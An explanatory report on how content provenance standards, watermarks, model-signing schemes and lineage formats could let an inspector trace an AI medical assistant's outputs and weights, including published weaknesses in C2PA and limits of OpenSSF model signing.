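Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Some of these don't require a false record. For example, a genuine photograph may have a trivial AI edit that its manifest describes accurately, but if a website reduces the manifest to the word "AI", viewers may dismiss the whole photograph as a fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit is, with a thumbnail of the earlier version where possible. In the opposite case, an AI image has a valid credential that falsely describes it as a camera photograph. Recovering a lost manifest won't help if the statement stored in it was untrue.

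IPTC wants generators to mark AI content in both C2PA manifests and ordinary metadata so that more platforms will detect it. This would probably produce more labels, but Young and colleagues point out that anyone can easily edit ordinary metadata, and they want platforms to distinguish it from signed records. Unsigned metadata may be enough to label a holiday picture as AI, but an inspector shouldn't rely on it to decide which company made a medical illustration.

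Visible marks have a similar problem. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a shorter account of the study, warns that people may take a visible mark at face value and never look at the more reliable record.

### What recovery restores, and who keeps the records

If the lookup succeeds, the inspector recovers what the vendor originally signed: the tool's name and version, the date, and perhaps an AI disclosure assertion. Information missing from the original, including a hash of the weights, is still missing.

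Someone who can detect only a file's watermark may learn much less than someone who can read its Content Credentials. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking service, includes a sample response in which the C2PA result gives the issuer, the model and the time of generation to the second. The watermark result has fields for the model and time, but both are empty. Even the C2PA result names the model only as "gpt-image", which looks like a product family rather than a fixed version. OpenAI also tells users not to infer a prompt, account or individual creator from a result, and not to treat "not detected" as proof that its tools didn't make the file.

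The inspector also needs a tool that can read the right watermark. OpenAI's service detects only OpenAI's own supported signals. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those detectors. Companies have some reason to restrict these tools, because attackers can use a public detector to learn how a watermark works. But if a vendor keeps its detector private, an inspector investigating that vendor must ask it to check for the watermark.

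Recovery also depends on someone keeping the manifests. C2PA allows for many repositories, with a directory service that records which one holds the manifest for a given watermark. Young and colleagues regard the best arrangement as an open research question and mention both a central collection and a decentralised one. In ten of the combinations they list, the file has no matching manifest, and the checker can read the watermark but the repository has no manifest for it. All ten give at most the lowest level of confidence.

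The vendor is the most obvious party to store the manifests, since it already creates them, but it also has the most to gain if an embarrassing one disappears. It could delete a manifest or replace it with a newly signed one. An independent archive would make this harder, as would a transparency log containing a hash of each manifest. The log could expose a later substitution without publishing the manifest's contents.

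Independent storage creates its own privacy risks, since some manifests include prompts with patients' details. C2PA also warns that when software fetches a remote manifest, whoever runs the server can record the viewer's IP address, which could endanger people in countries that punish them for viewing certain material.

From January 2027, California will require large platforms to retain provenance data where technically feasible, which should reduce the number of manifests that need to be recovered. Manifests for screenshots will still have to be recovered from a repository, which would need to keep its records for as long as patients can bring complaints. That may be longer than the vendor stays in business.

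## Can a valid Content Credential be false?

Suppose the inspector has the original syringe picture and every check on its manifest succeeds. The signature shows that the manifest's statements were signed with the vendor's key and haven't changed since, but they may still be false or incomplete. The manifest might name the wrong model because somebody at the vendor lied, or because LeafletDraw reads the name from a settings file that nobody updated after the last release.

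The terms used by checking software make it easy to forget that a valid credential can be false. A C2PA software library documented on Docs.rs gives one of three results: "invalid", "valid" or "trusted". A valid manifest is well formed and passes the cryptographic checks. A trusted one also has a signer whose certificate traces back to an authority on a trust list. Google Messages now displays Content Credentials under the more modest heading "How this was made". Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, warns that the feature won't show users whether something is real or fake.

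### Who gets onto the trust list

Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust decisions on the signer's identity. C2PA maintains a list of certificate authorities so that checkers can determine which signers to accept. An authority on the list issues a certificate to a product such as LeafletDraw, the product signs a manifest, and the checker traces the certificate back to the list. A second list covers time-stamping authorities, which receive a hash from the signing software and return a signed statement of the time.

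Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA has intended its list for hardware and software, not for people. The inspector can therefore use a trusted signature on the syringe picture to identify a product and the company behind it, but not the employee who configured the product or chose its model.

C2PA froze its earlier interim list on 1 January 2026. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a guide from a group that Adobe co-founded, explains that companies can keep using their old certificates until they expire, but C2PA will add no new certificates to that list. Checkers may consult both lists if they distinguish between them. According to the guide, C2PA's public Verify tool still used the interim list. A company certified only under the new list might therefore appear there as an unknown signer, and the inspector shouldn't treat that warning as a sign of forgery.

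To get a certificate under the new list, a company has to put its product through C2PA's conformance programme, which began in June 2025. C2PA describes the programme as a way to hold products and certificate authorities accountable, and it publishes a list of conforming products. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to those that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. The programme started with two security levels, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one. The certificate records the level, so checking software can read it.

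The comparison with Wi-Fi made the programme sound stricter than it was at that stage. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) summarises a talk given a month before the launch by Scott Perry, who helped to design the programme. He said that C2PA planned four levels of assurance but would begin with two, and that companies would at first declare for themselves that they met the requirements. "We don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable," Perry said. Audits were complicated and C2PA wanted to launch quickly, so it left independent assessment for later. Companies did have to submit an application for review and sign a legal agreement that C2PA could enforce.

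### The Nikon case

In September 2025, Nikon learned of a software fault in its Z6 III that let the camera sign images it had not taken. Adam Horshack, who found the fault, demonstrated it with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a jet. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon suspended its authenticity service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon also told customers that the credentials already attached to their images no longer counted as proof of origin, so photographers who had used the feature honestly lost their evidence too.

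The Nikon camera had a genuine certificate and used a genuine key to sign a false statement. Nobody had to break the cryptography, and Nikon did not intend to deceive anyone.

Withdrawing the false credentials was also harder than issuing them. Nikon switched off its checking service for all its cameras, but heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsely signed images. Heise thought the damage was probably minor because few people were using the credentials yet. It suggested that C2PA's member companies test one another's new camera software for such faults before release.

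Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, according to Golaszewski and colleagues. When they tested one of Horshack's AI images months later, Adobe's checker reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming checker, reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation.

### Five security goals

That image was one example in a broader study, published in April 2026 by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Hacker Factor, a computer-forensics company. Hacker Factor's founder, Neal Krawetz, has evaluated C2PA since 2021, according to UMBC (2026). The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of checking tools, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme.

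Their main method was formal analysis. Golaszewski and colleagues described C2PA's core protocols mathematically and looked for ways in which an attacker could make a signing tool and a checker disagree, for instance about the date of a signature. They also altered real files and ran them through real checkers. They judged C2PA against five goals:

| Goal | What it requires | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
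| Claim integrity | Checkers detect changes to the credential | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Checkers detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA |
| Timestamp agreement | The signing tool and the checker agree on the time | The researchers |
| Validator consistency | Checkers with the same specification version and trust lists agree on whether a credential is valid | The researchers |
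| Strong file integrity | Checkers detect changes anywhere in the file | The researchers |

They concluded that C2PA met none of the five goals. In this kind of analysis, a goal fails if an attacker can defeat it in some realistic situation, so the result doesn't indicate how many credentials are false. The researchers criticized how C2PA put the underlying cryptography together, not the cryptography itself. C2PA never promised to meet the last three goals, although a court would probably expect at least the first two of those three.

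The most serious finding is that C2PA doesn't require a checker to find out whether a certificate authority has revoked the signer's certificate. Someone who steals a signing key can therefore keep producing credentials that pass, even after the theft is public. Golaszewski and colleagues count this against all five goals, since a person with the key can sign anything.

They also found that someone could replace a credential's timestamp without detection, and that checkers then displayed the altered date as the original. This would matter to the inspector if, for example, the vendor changed its model on 2 November and the nurse made the picture on 3 November, because the date determines which weights the inspector should ask to see.

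Other parts of a file can change without detection because C2PA deliberately leaves them unprotected. For example, a camera can exclude a picture's location from the hash, since the photographer may want to remove it before publishing. The researchers changed the location recorded with a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a conforming checker displayed the false location without a warning. This happened even though the Pixel 10 family was the first to reach the programme's higher security level.

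Conforming checkers also disagreed in other cases, including on whether AI had generated an image. The researchers attribute this to missing information (such as which version of the specification a signer had used), permissive rules, and certification that doesn't examine a product's source code. They found that the conformance programme relied largely on companies' own reports and set no security requirements for checkers, which fits Perry's account of the launch. C2PA may have tightened the programme since version 0.1. The researchers want independent security audits of certified products.

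### C2PA's reasons for its revocation rule

C2PA doesn't require checkers to look up revoked certificates because, as the Content Authenticity Initiative explains, a trusted timestamp can show that a signature was made while the certificate was still good. A checker can then accept the signature years later without contacting anyone. Skipping the lookup also protects privacy, since whoever runs the server would learn from a query that somebody is looking at a file signed with that certificate.

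The timestamp argument works well for a certificate that expired, or one that an authority revoked because a company closed. It doesn't work for Nikon, because the camera's certificate was valid when it signed the pug picture. An accurate timestamp would only confirm that the false signature came before the revocation. The argument also depends on the checker seeing the original timestamp, and Golaszewski and colleagues showed that the checker might not see it.

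The privacy argument is weaker than it looks. The specification allows checkers to ask about individual certificates but forbids them from using downloadable lists of revoked ones. The researchers point out that a list is better for privacy, since a checker can download all of it without revealing which entry mattered. Checking tools already reveal a good deal. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, cites the same study's finding that web-based checkers receive the whole file, the user's IP address and the time of the check. Even checking on the user's own device sent a signal to a server every minute during a session. An inspector who wanted to keep her investigation quiet might prefer to work offline with a downloaded revocation list.

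Accurate credentials can also fail validation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. C2PA says, however, that content signed with an interim-list certificate while the certificate was valid will always count as valid under the old trust model. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A missing timestamp might also be involved, since timestamps are optional and, without one, a checker can't determine whether the content was signed before the certificate expired. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts a year isn't adequate for those records.

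The researchers report that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but they don't list which. C2PA's notes on version 2.3 include two changes that should help checkers agree. A signer may now declare which version of the specification it followed and which trust list it used to check any ingredients, though both declarations are optional. Version 2.3 also gave signers more ways to exclude parts of a file from the hash, which is the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

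They write that version 2.4 "does not address any of our concerns." That version introduced the AI disclosure assertion, which gave signers a standard place to name a model, but the known problems with revocation and timestamps remained.

C2PA did announce in September 2024 that version 2.1 had dealt with every publicly disclosed vulnerability, so a later version may well deal with these too. Security agencies have also been more favourable than the study. In January 2025, the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada and the UK published *Content Credentials*, guidance that presented the technology as a useful way to establish where media came from. But *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agencies also acknowledge in that guidance that a legitimate signer can sign a misleading statement.

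### When the watermark contradicts the manifest

Nemecek and colleagues showed that an image can have a valid manifest that omits its AI origin while a watermark in its pixels identifies it as AI-generated. The public Verify tool reads only the manifest, so it displayed the image as a person's edit and didn't mention AI. It did warn that it didn't recognise the signer, because the researchers had made their own certificate.

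Their remedy is to run both checks and compare the results. If the manifest is valid but doesn't disclose AI, and a detector finds an AI watermark, the software flags a contradiction. They tested this on 3,500 images, made up of seven versions each of 500 AI-generated pictures. Some versions had no manifest, some had an accurate one and some had a misleading one. They also compressed, cropped or otherwise degraded some of the pictures with misleading manifests, as might happen on social media. The joint check classified all 3,500 images correctly.

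The perfect score is probably due more to the watermark than to the comparison. The watermark was a string of 256 bits, and the detector counted it as present if it read at least 75% of them correctly. On pictures without the watermark, it matched about 50% on average, the same as guessing. On the worst of the watermarked pictures, it read 90% correctly. This wide gap left the software with almost no difficult cases.

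An inspector would have a harder time than the researchers, who had chosen the watermark themselves and knew how to read it. She might need a detector from each company whose generator the vendor could have used. A less durable watermark could also disappear, and then nothing would contradict the false manifest. A smaller problem is that the rule, as the researchers describe it, checks only for "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". A practical version would also need to accept C2PA's values for AI-edited photographs and composites, or it would wrongly flag some honest signers.

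According to the C2PA white paper, the version 2.4 rules require a source type for newly generated files. A similar requirement applies to tools that use AI to modify an existing file. Earlier C2PA guidance for implementers already required a source type for media created by a generative model. Nemecek and colleagues therefore overstate the case for AI generators when they say, several times, that C2PA doesn't mandate disclosure of AI origin.

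Their claim is more accurate for editing programs. Suppose someone opens an AI picture that has lost its credential, adjusts the colours and exports it with a new manifest. The program may record that the picture came from a generator if it has that information, but the white paper doesn't require it to check. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA require signing software to look for existing watermarks before signing.

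Stricter rules would still depend on signers following them. A checker might detect that a required source type is missing, but not that a correctly formatted entry is false.

### Who signs the model's name

A camera's signature is useful as evidence in large part because the photographer who might profit from a fake doesn't normally control the signing key, and the camera maker, which does, usually has little to gain from any particular fake. Nikon, for example, had no stake in whether people believed a pug could fly a jet, and a scandal was bad for its business.

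For the name of an AI model, the separation mostly disappears, because the clinic's vendor chooses the model, writes the software that fills in the name, and controls the key that signs it. The vendor could sign a false name without a software fault or a stolen key. It may also have the strongest reason to give a false name. For example, it might have promised the clinic an expensive model and switched to a cheaper one, or kept using a model after a safety test went badly.

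The safeguards described above would do little to stop a vendor from signing a false model name. A place on the trust list helps establish which company's product signed the manifest. A higher assurance level means stronger protection for the product and its signing key, even if the company lies. Comparing the manifest with a watermark can expose an AI picture that someone passes off as human work, but a watermark that means only "AI-generated" would be accurate for either of the vendor's models. If the watermark also contains a model name, the vendor wrote that name too, so the manifest and watermark could contain the same false name.

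The inspector can still confront the vendor with its own signed record if, for instance, the hosting company's logs show that another model ran that morning. The vendor could reply that somebody had stolen its key, or that the manifest's date wasn't the original. She could test those excuses if revocation checks were reliable and nobody could replace the timestamps, but under version 2.4 she might have to take them seriously.

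## What does a signature on a model's weights prove?

The model name in a Content Credential is text that the vendor's software filled in, and it can stay the same while the model changes. A signature on the weights is more exact because it commits the signer to the contents of particular files. The main standard for such signatures is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation published in June 2025. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop it.

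### One signature for a folder of files

An open-weight model usually arrives as a folder. Besides the weights, which often fill several files, it contains a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the network processes. A faulty tokenizer could ruin the medicine assistant's answers even if every weight were correct. OMS therefore covers the whole folder with a single signature, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain. Signing has four steps:

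1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in one statement.
3. It signs the statement with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the statement, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, often called model.sig.

The model's own files don't change. For the open model that the clinic's vendor downloaded, the signature file might contain this, with invented values:

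```
STATEMENT
  config.json                  hash 3fa1...
  tokenizer.json               hash 77c0...
  weights-part-1.safetensors   hash e29b...
  weights-part-2.safetensors   hash 04d8...

SIGNATURE over the whole statement

FOR CHECKING
  the signer's certificate, and a log entry if there is one
```

According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool first verifies the signature on the statement, then hashes the files on the user's disk again and compares the results with the list.

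Hashing takes nearly all of the time needed to sign a model. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) timed hashing and signing on a server with 128 virtual processors. A 14 GB version of Google's Gemma took 1.4 seconds, while the largest Llama 3.1 model, at 2,276 GB, took 32 minutes. A company that serves models can avoid most of this delay by hashing the files as they download. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that doing so added less than 0.1% to the delivery time for 140 GB of files, whereas hashing them after the download added 53%.

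### Whose signature is it?

OMS lets publishers choose how to connect the signing key to a name. A company can get a certificate from an authority, issue its own, or just publish its public key. With either of the last two, users have to find out from somewhere else whose key it is. Long-lived keys can also leak, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that attackers could then use them to sign malicious files.

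Sigstore, an open-source project, ties signatures to login accounts so that publishers don't have to look after keys. If the clinic's vendor used it, signing would work like this:

1. An employee logs in through a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which confirms to Sigstore who has logged in.
2. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate linking the public key to the account. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes.
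3. The tool signs the statement and has no further use for the private key.
4. The tool sends the signature, the certificate and a hash to Sigstore's public transparency log, which returns a proof that it has added the entry.

Users can use the certificate and this proof to check the signature even after the ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

Short-lived certificates avoid much of the trouble with revocation that Golaszewski and colleagues found in C2PA, because a stolen signing key soon becomes useless. However, a thief who logs in to a stolen account, or an employee acting without permission, could still sign a model in the vendor's name. The log can't prevent this, but it would contain a public entry that the vendor hadn't expected. Sigstore therefore advises signers to monitor the log for their own names.

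The person checking must also state which account they expect to have signed the model. For its Granite models, IBM tells users to look for the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's login service. OMS has no equivalent of C2PA's trust list, so the inspector would need to know which account the vendor uses for its releases. It would be best to get that in writing before a dispute starts, because the vendor could otherwise disown an inconvenient signature by claiming it came from an unofficial account.

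### Why the clinic's copy matches nothing

Suppose the developer of the open model signed its release. The vendor downloads the folder and verifies that it contains the files the developer published. The vendor then fine-tunes the model on medical conversations and compresses the result to four bits per weight. The new weight file's hash isn't on the developer's list.

If the inspector later gets this file from the hosting company, she can learn from the developer's signature only that the file isn't one of the developer's originals. She would get the same result for a model that another company had trained from scratch, even though the compressed assistant may answer almost every question as it did before compression.

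| What the inspector finds on the server | Does it match the developer's signature? | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| The downloaded files | Yes | As the developer released it |
| The same weights saved in another file format | No | Essentially the same |
| A four-bit copy | No | Often nearly the same |
| A fine-tuned copy | No | Possibly very different |
| The downloaded files, plus a separate file of extra weights | Yes, for the downloaded files | Possibly very different |

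The case in the last row is the most misleading for an overseer. When fine-tuning only adds a file of extra weights, called an adapter, the server combines that file with the unchanged model at run time. Every original file still passes the check, but the clinic's patients are talking to a different model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists this kind of run-time combination as a difficulty for model signing. An inspector should therefore ask what else the server loads.

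Compression causes the opposite problem, because compressing the same weights twice can produce files with different hashes even without tampering. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied GGUF, a common file format for running compressed models on personal computers. They compressed the same weights with the same version of a program, changing only a compiler setting that affects how the computer rounds certain sums, and got two different files. The two copies had perplexities of 10.750 and 10.744, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

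Some differences between files don't change the numbers. In two of the files that Liu and Tsai recreated, a few bytes differed from the published version but represented the same values. The compression program can also write a file's location on the engineer's disk into its output, so two engineers could make the same copy in different folders and get different hashes for the whole file.

An inspector could try to get around this by repeating the vendor's compression and comparing the result. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026 and judged 198 suitable for the test. None recorded enough for an outsider to recreate the compressed file bit for bit with confidence. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) appeared to be available, but the publishers hadn't recorded the software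 environment they used.

The zero is due more to poor records than to the task being impossible. In a trial with eight compressed files from four models, the information on the models' pages was enough to recreate only one file. When the researchers added the compiler setting and the number of bits used for each part of the model, they recreated seven of the eight on one common type of processor. A vendor could easily record both details. Recreating the clinic's assistant would also require the fine-tuned weights from before compression, which the vendor may not want to share.

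The vendor could also sign the compressed file itself. CoSAI recommends a new signature whenever someone fine-tunes, compresses or otherwise alters a model. The inspector could then match the host's file to the vendor's release, which is probably the match she needs most. But Liu and Tsai point out that such a signature shows only who released the compressed copy, not that they made it from the signed original. Showing that too would take a record of how the vendor built the model, or a successful attempt to repeat the work.

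### The case for signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues, who wrote the software they recommend, argue that people who download open models have to take too much on trust. A model's page may name its publisher and describe its training, but nothing stops the publisher from lying. Other people can also impersonate a publisher. Researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have let a stranger upload files under someone else's name. With a signature, the vendor can detect altered files even if the website hosting them is compromised.

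The transparency log also protects against a publisher that gives some customers a different version of a model. If every genuine release has to appear in the log, a developer that gives one clinic a special version must log it publicly, or the clinic's check will fail. Meiklejohn and colleagues borrowed this approach from website security certificates, where public logs help site owners notice certificates that an authority should never have issued.

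They also set out the opposing view that other problems with open models are more urgent, that the tools are changing too fast to standardise, and that any solution would add too much overhead. Their timings answer the objection about overhead well. To deal with changing tools, they propose that model-sharing sites add signing at upload, so that developers needn't change their training software. They don't really answer the point about urgency, and signing would not have made the clinic's assistant any better at doses.

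CoSAI makes a broader case based on accountability. In its scheme, every signed statement about a model has a named claimant, and users decide which claimants to believe. A statement might give a model's hash, describe how it was built, or report its score on a test. If a claim proves false, everyone can see who made it and trust that party less in future. This aim is realistic because the cryptography only has to establish who made the claim.

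CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Meiklejohn and colleagues likewise write that users can't learn from a signature alone what a model does or how its publisher made it.

CoSAI goes too far, however, when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". If the compressed assistant gave the wrong dose, the vendor's signature would help the inspector show that the vendor released that file. Signing might protect a vendor whose model someone else altered, but it should make a careless vendor easier to hold responsible.

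### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The example in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Users check it against NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature establishes that NVIDIA published this copy but is not direct evidence that the model came from Meta. An inspector who wanted to trace the file to its developer would also need a signature from Meta.

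Elsewhere, adoption looks more tentative. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, among the places that have integrated OMS, but also calls the Kaggle work an experiment and a prototype. The prototype automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This is convenient, but it can't show whether somebody changed the files between training and upload. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible for this reason. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it might change in ways that break existing uses.

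The available measurements are of an older kind of signature, which Hugging Face lets publishers add to the changes they make to a model's folder. Hugging Face has more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Meiklejohn and colleagues, drawing partly on Schorlemmer's *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), report that fewer than 2% of its models used this feature. Those measurements predate OMS, so they don't show how many models have an OMS signature today. Ordinary programmers sign more often, though still not routinely. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion recorded changes to software.

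Experience with software suggests that optional signatures won't be enough. The Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python software, dropped its older signing feature after few publishers used it and users couldn't verify many of the signatures. Maven Central, which distributes Java software, requires a signature on every package. Model-sharing sites could impose the same rule, and signing models automatically at upload would make it fairly easy for publishers to comply.

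### The signed file and the served file

Even if every publisher signed every model, the patient typing into a chat window still couldn't see the files behind it. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, objects that Sigstore covers stored model files but not the answers a running model produces. The vendor could sign one file and tell the host to serve another. This would require no forgery, and every check on the signed file would succeed.

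NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* covers models that customers run with NVIDIA's packaged serving software. The user looks up which version the software has selected, downloads those files again into a new folder, and checks the signature on the new copy. This does not check the signature on the copy that answers questions. The serving software separately compares its own downloads with stored checksums, which are short values used to detect changed files. A cautious customer can learn a lot from the two checks together.

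Servers could check signatures when they load a model, but few seem to do so automatically. Kliukovkin reports that enforcing signatures on downloaded models is still a manual job in KServe, a widely used open-source platform for serving models. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe refuse to start a model whose signature is missing or wrong, and the KServe community was still reviewing the design in July 2026. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a separate tool that checks a model's signature and the signer's identity, but Kliukovkin says it covers only workloads that an operator has marked for checking.

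Automatic checks could also accept an outdated model. If the vendor discovers the dosing error and releases a signed, corrected assistant, but the host keeps loading last month's version, the old signature is still genuine. Kliukovkin's design would reduce this risk by checking the model's name and, where available, its version as well as the signer, but it doesn't specify how a server would know which version is current. A check at startup also can't detect later changes to the files.

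Signing is still worth doing, because every stronger check needs something to compare its result with. If the vendor signed the assistant's files and logged the signature in October, it can't pass off a different set in December as the October release. A safety tester can put the files' hashes in a report, and a hospital can write them into a contract. If the inspector obtains the files from the host's disk, she can check them against the signed hashes in minutes. If a processor reported the hash of the model it had loaded, she would need the signed hashes to tell which model it was.

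Companies that never release their weights could also publish a signed list of their files' hashes, which wouldn't reveal the weights. Customers could do little with this list, but a regulator or court-appointed expert with access to the company's servers could check whether the files there matched the hashes it had published.

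## How do the standards record what a model was built from?

The vendor's signature on its October release doesn't show what the release was built from. The inspector may need to know, because a dosing error in the base model could also be in every other product built from it. An error in the vendor's medical conversations would probably affect only the vendor's customers.

This is the assistant's lineage, with letters standing for hashes:

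```
BASE MODEL           weights A    signed by the open model's developer
    |
    |  the vendor fine-tunes it on medical conversations (dataset D)
    v
FINE-TUNED MODEL     weights B
    |
    |  the vendor compresses it to four bits
    v
RELEASED ASSISTANT   weights C    signed by the vendor in October
```

To follow the chain, the inspector needs a record of each step that lists the hashes of its inputs and outputs. She starts with C, from the host's disk, and looks for a record that has C as its output. That record lists B as the input, and the record for B lists A and D as inputs. If A is on the list that the base model's developer signed, she knows which developer to ask about the original training.

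The provenance chain is most likely to break at the uncompressed version of the model. Nobody runs that version, so the vendor has little reason to publish or even keep it. If no record connects it to the compressed version, the only evidence that the assistant came from the signed base model will be the vendor's word.

A false link is harder to notice than a missing one. Suppose the vendor started from a copy of A that a hobbyist had fine-tuned on health forum posts, but recorded A itself as the source because the original developer's name looked more respectable. Every hash would match a real file and every signature would verify, so the inspector would question the wrong developer.

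Several formats can record what a model was built from. They differ in who makes the statement and, more importantly, in whether it must mention the base model.

### C2PA credentials for models

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to use Content Credentials for models and datasets as well as pictures. Dataset files generally can't hold a credential, so the publisher keeps it in a separate file that gives the dataset's address. The guidance's main example is a model that finds brain tumours in scans. The model's credential has separate entries for the network architecture, the parameters and the training data, each with a web address and a hash.

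This is more exact than the AI disclosure assertion, which has no standard field for a hash of the weights. The guidance also suggests listing the model as an ingredient of whatever it produces. If the vendor did this for the syringe picture, the inspector could trace the picture to a particular set of weights, and then to the model's own ingredients.

C2PA treats a fine-tuned model as having two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, so the credential for B would list A and D. The guidance gives less attention to quantisation. Its section on compression concerns formats such as gzip, which restore the original file exactly. The vendor could presumably list B as an ingredient of C, although C2PA gives no example of this.

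C2PA allows two ways to record a LoRA adapter, the most popular kind of add-on file from fine-tuning. The vendor can describe the adapter as if it were a fine-tuned model, with the base model and the dataset as its ingredients. Readers of the record must then know that an adapter can't run without its base. Alternatively, the vendor can list the adapter and the base as two models that produce the answer together, called an ensemble. This makes the dependency more obvious, but C2PA says it doesn't yet provide guidance on how to represent ensembles, so the vendor would have to work out the format itself.

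C2PA also recommends credentials for checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Each credential would list the previous checkpoint and the data used since. An overseer could then see that two products came from the same checkpoint, even if they diverged before the final release. But C2PA accepts a record of only the final model if the developer has no intermediate checkpoints or won't use them for a release.

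These are recommendations. According to the guidance, the most basic model credential gives the type of model and lets the user check the signature and detect tampering. A developer could provide such a credential without naming a base model.

C2PA's version 1.4 guidance opens with the same text as the later version 2.2 guidance. Parts of the approach have lasted into 2026, since version 2.4's disclosure assertion uses similar codes for model types and the July white paper also treats training datasets as ingredients. However, the older guidance labels training data "componentOf" the model, while the white paper uses "inputTo" for a dataset. Software that checks for only one of these labels could miss datasets recorded with the other.

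Tools for creating these credentials exist, but no major developer seems to publish them with its models. A code library documented on Lib.rs can build a C2PA-style manifest for a model and add datasets as ingredients. In the library's example, the developer supplies the model's name, version and hash.

### Records from the system that did the training

Under C2PA, the vendor would normally write and sign the model's history itself. Software engineers also use SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provenance, a format in which the system that built a file generates this statement. SLSA comes from OpenSSF, the foundation behind the model-signing standard.

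SLSA provenance uses a general format for supply-chain attestations called in-toto. An in-toto statement has a "subject", which lists the output files and their hashes, and a "predicate", which contains the claims about them. For a fine-tuning job, the two parts together might look like this, with invented values and simplified labels:

```
SUBJECT
  fine-tuned weights       hash B

PREDICATE
  type of build:           fine-tuning job
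  settings from the user:  training script, number of passes
  other inputs:            base model, hash A
                           medical conversations, hash D
  builder:                 the cloud company's training service
```

SLSA requires provenance to record the type of build, the user's settings and the identity of the builder. Listing the other inputs is optional, and SLSA requires only a best effort to make that list complete. This gap may be tolerable for an ordinary program, because someone with the source code can often find out what else it needs. But for the clinic's assistant, the optional list would contain both the base model and the medical data.

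The format is still an improvement when the builder is independent of the vendor. If a cloud company's service fetched the base model and ran the training, it could record which files it had loaded and sign the result with its own key. SLSA's higher levels also require the service to prevent the customer's job from accessing that key. The vendor would then find it much harder to claim it had started from A when it had used the hobbyist's copy.

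If the vendor trained the model on its own computers, though, it would also be the builder, and the inspector would again be relying on the vendor's word. Even an honest cloud company can only report what its system observed. It can record the hash of the medical conversations, but not whether a doctor checked them or the patients agreed to their use.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes the AI version as extending the software version beyond code to cover datasets, model documentation and training environments. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX has a set of fields for AI called the AI profile, and CycloneDX can describe a machine-learning model as a type of component.

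A bill of materials lists a product's components, so it suits some kinds of lineage better than others. If the vendor used an adapter, the base model is a component of the assistant because the server loads it. If the vendor changed all the weights, the base model is an ancestor whose original files are no longer in the product. SPDX can record this with relationships for ancestors and training data, and CycloneDX has a "pedigree" field for whatever a component came from, but neither format requires these to be filled in.

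| Format | Required | Optional | Who normally makes the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA model credential | A hash of the files, an action and a signature | Base model, datasets and checkpoints | The publisher |
| SLSA provenance | Output hashes, type of build, user's settings and builder | Base model, datasets and other inputs | The system that ran the build |
| SPDX AI profile | Basic details such as supplier, version and download location | Ancestors, training data and limitations | The publisher, or a tool |
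| CycloneDX | The format and its version, and a type and name for each component | Pedigree, datasets, hashes and model documentation | The publisher, or a tool |

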